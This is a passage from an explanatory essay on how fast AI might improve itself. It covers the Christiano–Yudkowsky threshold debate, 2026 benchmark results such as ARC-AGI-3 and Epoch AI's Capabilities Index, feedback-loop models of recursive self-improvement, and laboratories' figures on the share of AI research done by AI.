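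Cotra pointed out that both men seemed to accept that there was a threshold. Current systems could not improve themselves this way in any amount of time, so at some point the time needed must go from infinite to finite. She thought Yudkowsky expected it to start out fairly short, while Christiano expected it to start out long and then keep falling. Christiano agreed that this was probably their main disagreement. AlphaGo and GPT-3 provide almost no evidence about it, because neither could do AI research.

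Christiano's version could still be very fast. He imagined AI output doubling once a year until AI took over the research. The next doubling would then take six months, and the one after that three. If each doubling continued to take half as long as the last, all of them from the six-month one onward would fit into a single year. Some physical limit would presumably stop the process first.

### Test scores in 2026

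More recent evidence comes from systems much closer to doing AI research. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to work out, and people can solve all of them. The best AI score was 0.5% when the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

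AI Impacts' formula cannot give a size in years for the apparent jump from 0.5% to 62.7% in under six months, because there was no earlier trend to compare it with. The starting score was also low partly because the foundation looks for puzzles that people can solve and current AI cannot, so scores on a new test tend to start near zero.

The same three scores look much steadier when each is divided by the percentage still needed to reach 100%. This ratio was about 0.005 in March, 0.43 in July and 1.7 in September, growing by a factor of about three per month both before and after July. Three points from different models cannot establish a trend, but there is no sudden break between them on this scale.

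The result also depends on the *harness*, the software that passes information between the model and the test. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness the foundation uses to compare models. On the same day, it scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. Changing the harness raised Astra's score by 37 points, more than the gap between Opus 5 and Astra.

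Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, rose much more evenly. The best score went from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives a pace of about 15 points a year after April 2024, around 90% faster than before. The index therefore shows steady progress over the last two years and an acceleration over a longer period, while ARC-AGI-3 appears to show a jump, so people on either side could cite a 2026 graph.

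A change in slope can matter as much as a jump. If the earlier pace was about 8 points a year, the index is now roughly two years ahead of that trend, although it never jumped. Like GPT-3's average scores, the index could rise steadily even if the few abilities that matter most for takeoff jumped.

The index also suggests that ten years is too high a bar for a discontinuity in a field that moves this quickly. GPT-4 scored about 126 in 2023, 41 points below Astra, which is less than three years of progress at 15 points a year. A single system three years ahead of trend would therefore add more than the whole gain from GPT-4 to Astra. Most people would find that very sudden, but AI Impacts would not count it as a discontinuity.

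### AI's contribution to AI research

The most direct evidence on Yudkowsky's threshold is how much AI speeds up its own development. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models this as a set of feedback loops. In this model, each link in a loop has an *elasticity*, the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another, and the strength of the loop is the product of its elasticities.

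Suppose that 1% better AI raises research output by 0.5%, and that 1% more research output makes AI 0.8% better. The strength of the feedback is the product of the two, 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. An initial gain of 1% then leads to a further 0.4%, which leads to another 0.16%, and the total comes to about 1.7%. With a product of 0.9 the total would be 10%, and with a product of 1 or more it would grow without limit. This is the same sum as in Fermi's pile, with the strength of the feedback in place of *k*.

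A rough calculation by Cunningham and colleagues suggests that the real loops are not yet strong enough for a self-sustaining acceleration but appear to be getting stronger. They also warn that AI might get better at the benchmarks used in AI research without improving as much at other valuable work. An acceleration inside laboratories could then have much less effect outside them.

Terminology makes this evidence harder to interpret. In a note published by METR (2026), two of the paper's authors write that differing definitions of "recursive self-improvement" have caused a lot of confusion. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses the term even when humans still do almost all the work. Self-improvement has already begun by that definition, but this doesn't show whether the feedback is strong enough to sustain itself.

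The laboratories' own figures show AI doing a rapidly growing share of the work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote over 80% of the company's merged code in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. It also says that fully autonomous self-improvement has not arrived and is not inevitable. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise the work Claude leads, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

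In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern" that can complete well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI based this judgment on its own measurements, and people still set its research priorities. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, 2026) reported that over half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human intervention.

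Outside tests are less favourable. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents research questions from unpublished work for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected the results in both cases. These are only two cases, but they suggest that writing code is no longer the hardest part of research for AI to take over.

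AI could do a large share of research work without producing an equally large gain in speed. If it did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast. *AI boosts worker productivity* (MIT Sloan, 2026) describes a similar gap in ordinary software development, where Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads.

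Epoch AI's index is consistent with this. It kept rising at about the same rate while Claude went from writing a few per cent of Anthropic's code to writing most of it. If AI was already speeding up research a great deal, something else must have been slowing progress by a similar amount, such as the growing difficulty of finding improvements.

Steady progress may not last, however. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a model in which AI progress becomes self-amplifying when feedback is stronger than the rising difficulty of research. In this model, AI development can pass that threshold before any acceleration is visible. Progress can also be fast without self-amplification because researchers are more productive, so the faster pace since 2024 is not evidence that AI has passed the threshold. Improvements that spread between companies can also make the whole field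 self-amplifying even when no single company is.

People still disagree about what will happen as AI takes over the remaining human work. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that friction will keep progress closer to linear than exponential, because adding computing power and agents also adds waste and repetition. Forethought discusses the hypothesis that AI able to handle the whole research process would be a critical threshold. Arithmetic gives this some support. If people still do 10% of the work at their old pace, research can be at most ten times as fast as before, and if they do 1%, at most a hundred times. A steady rise in AI's share of the work could therefore produce most of its acceleration near the end, unless computing power or slow experiments limit research first.
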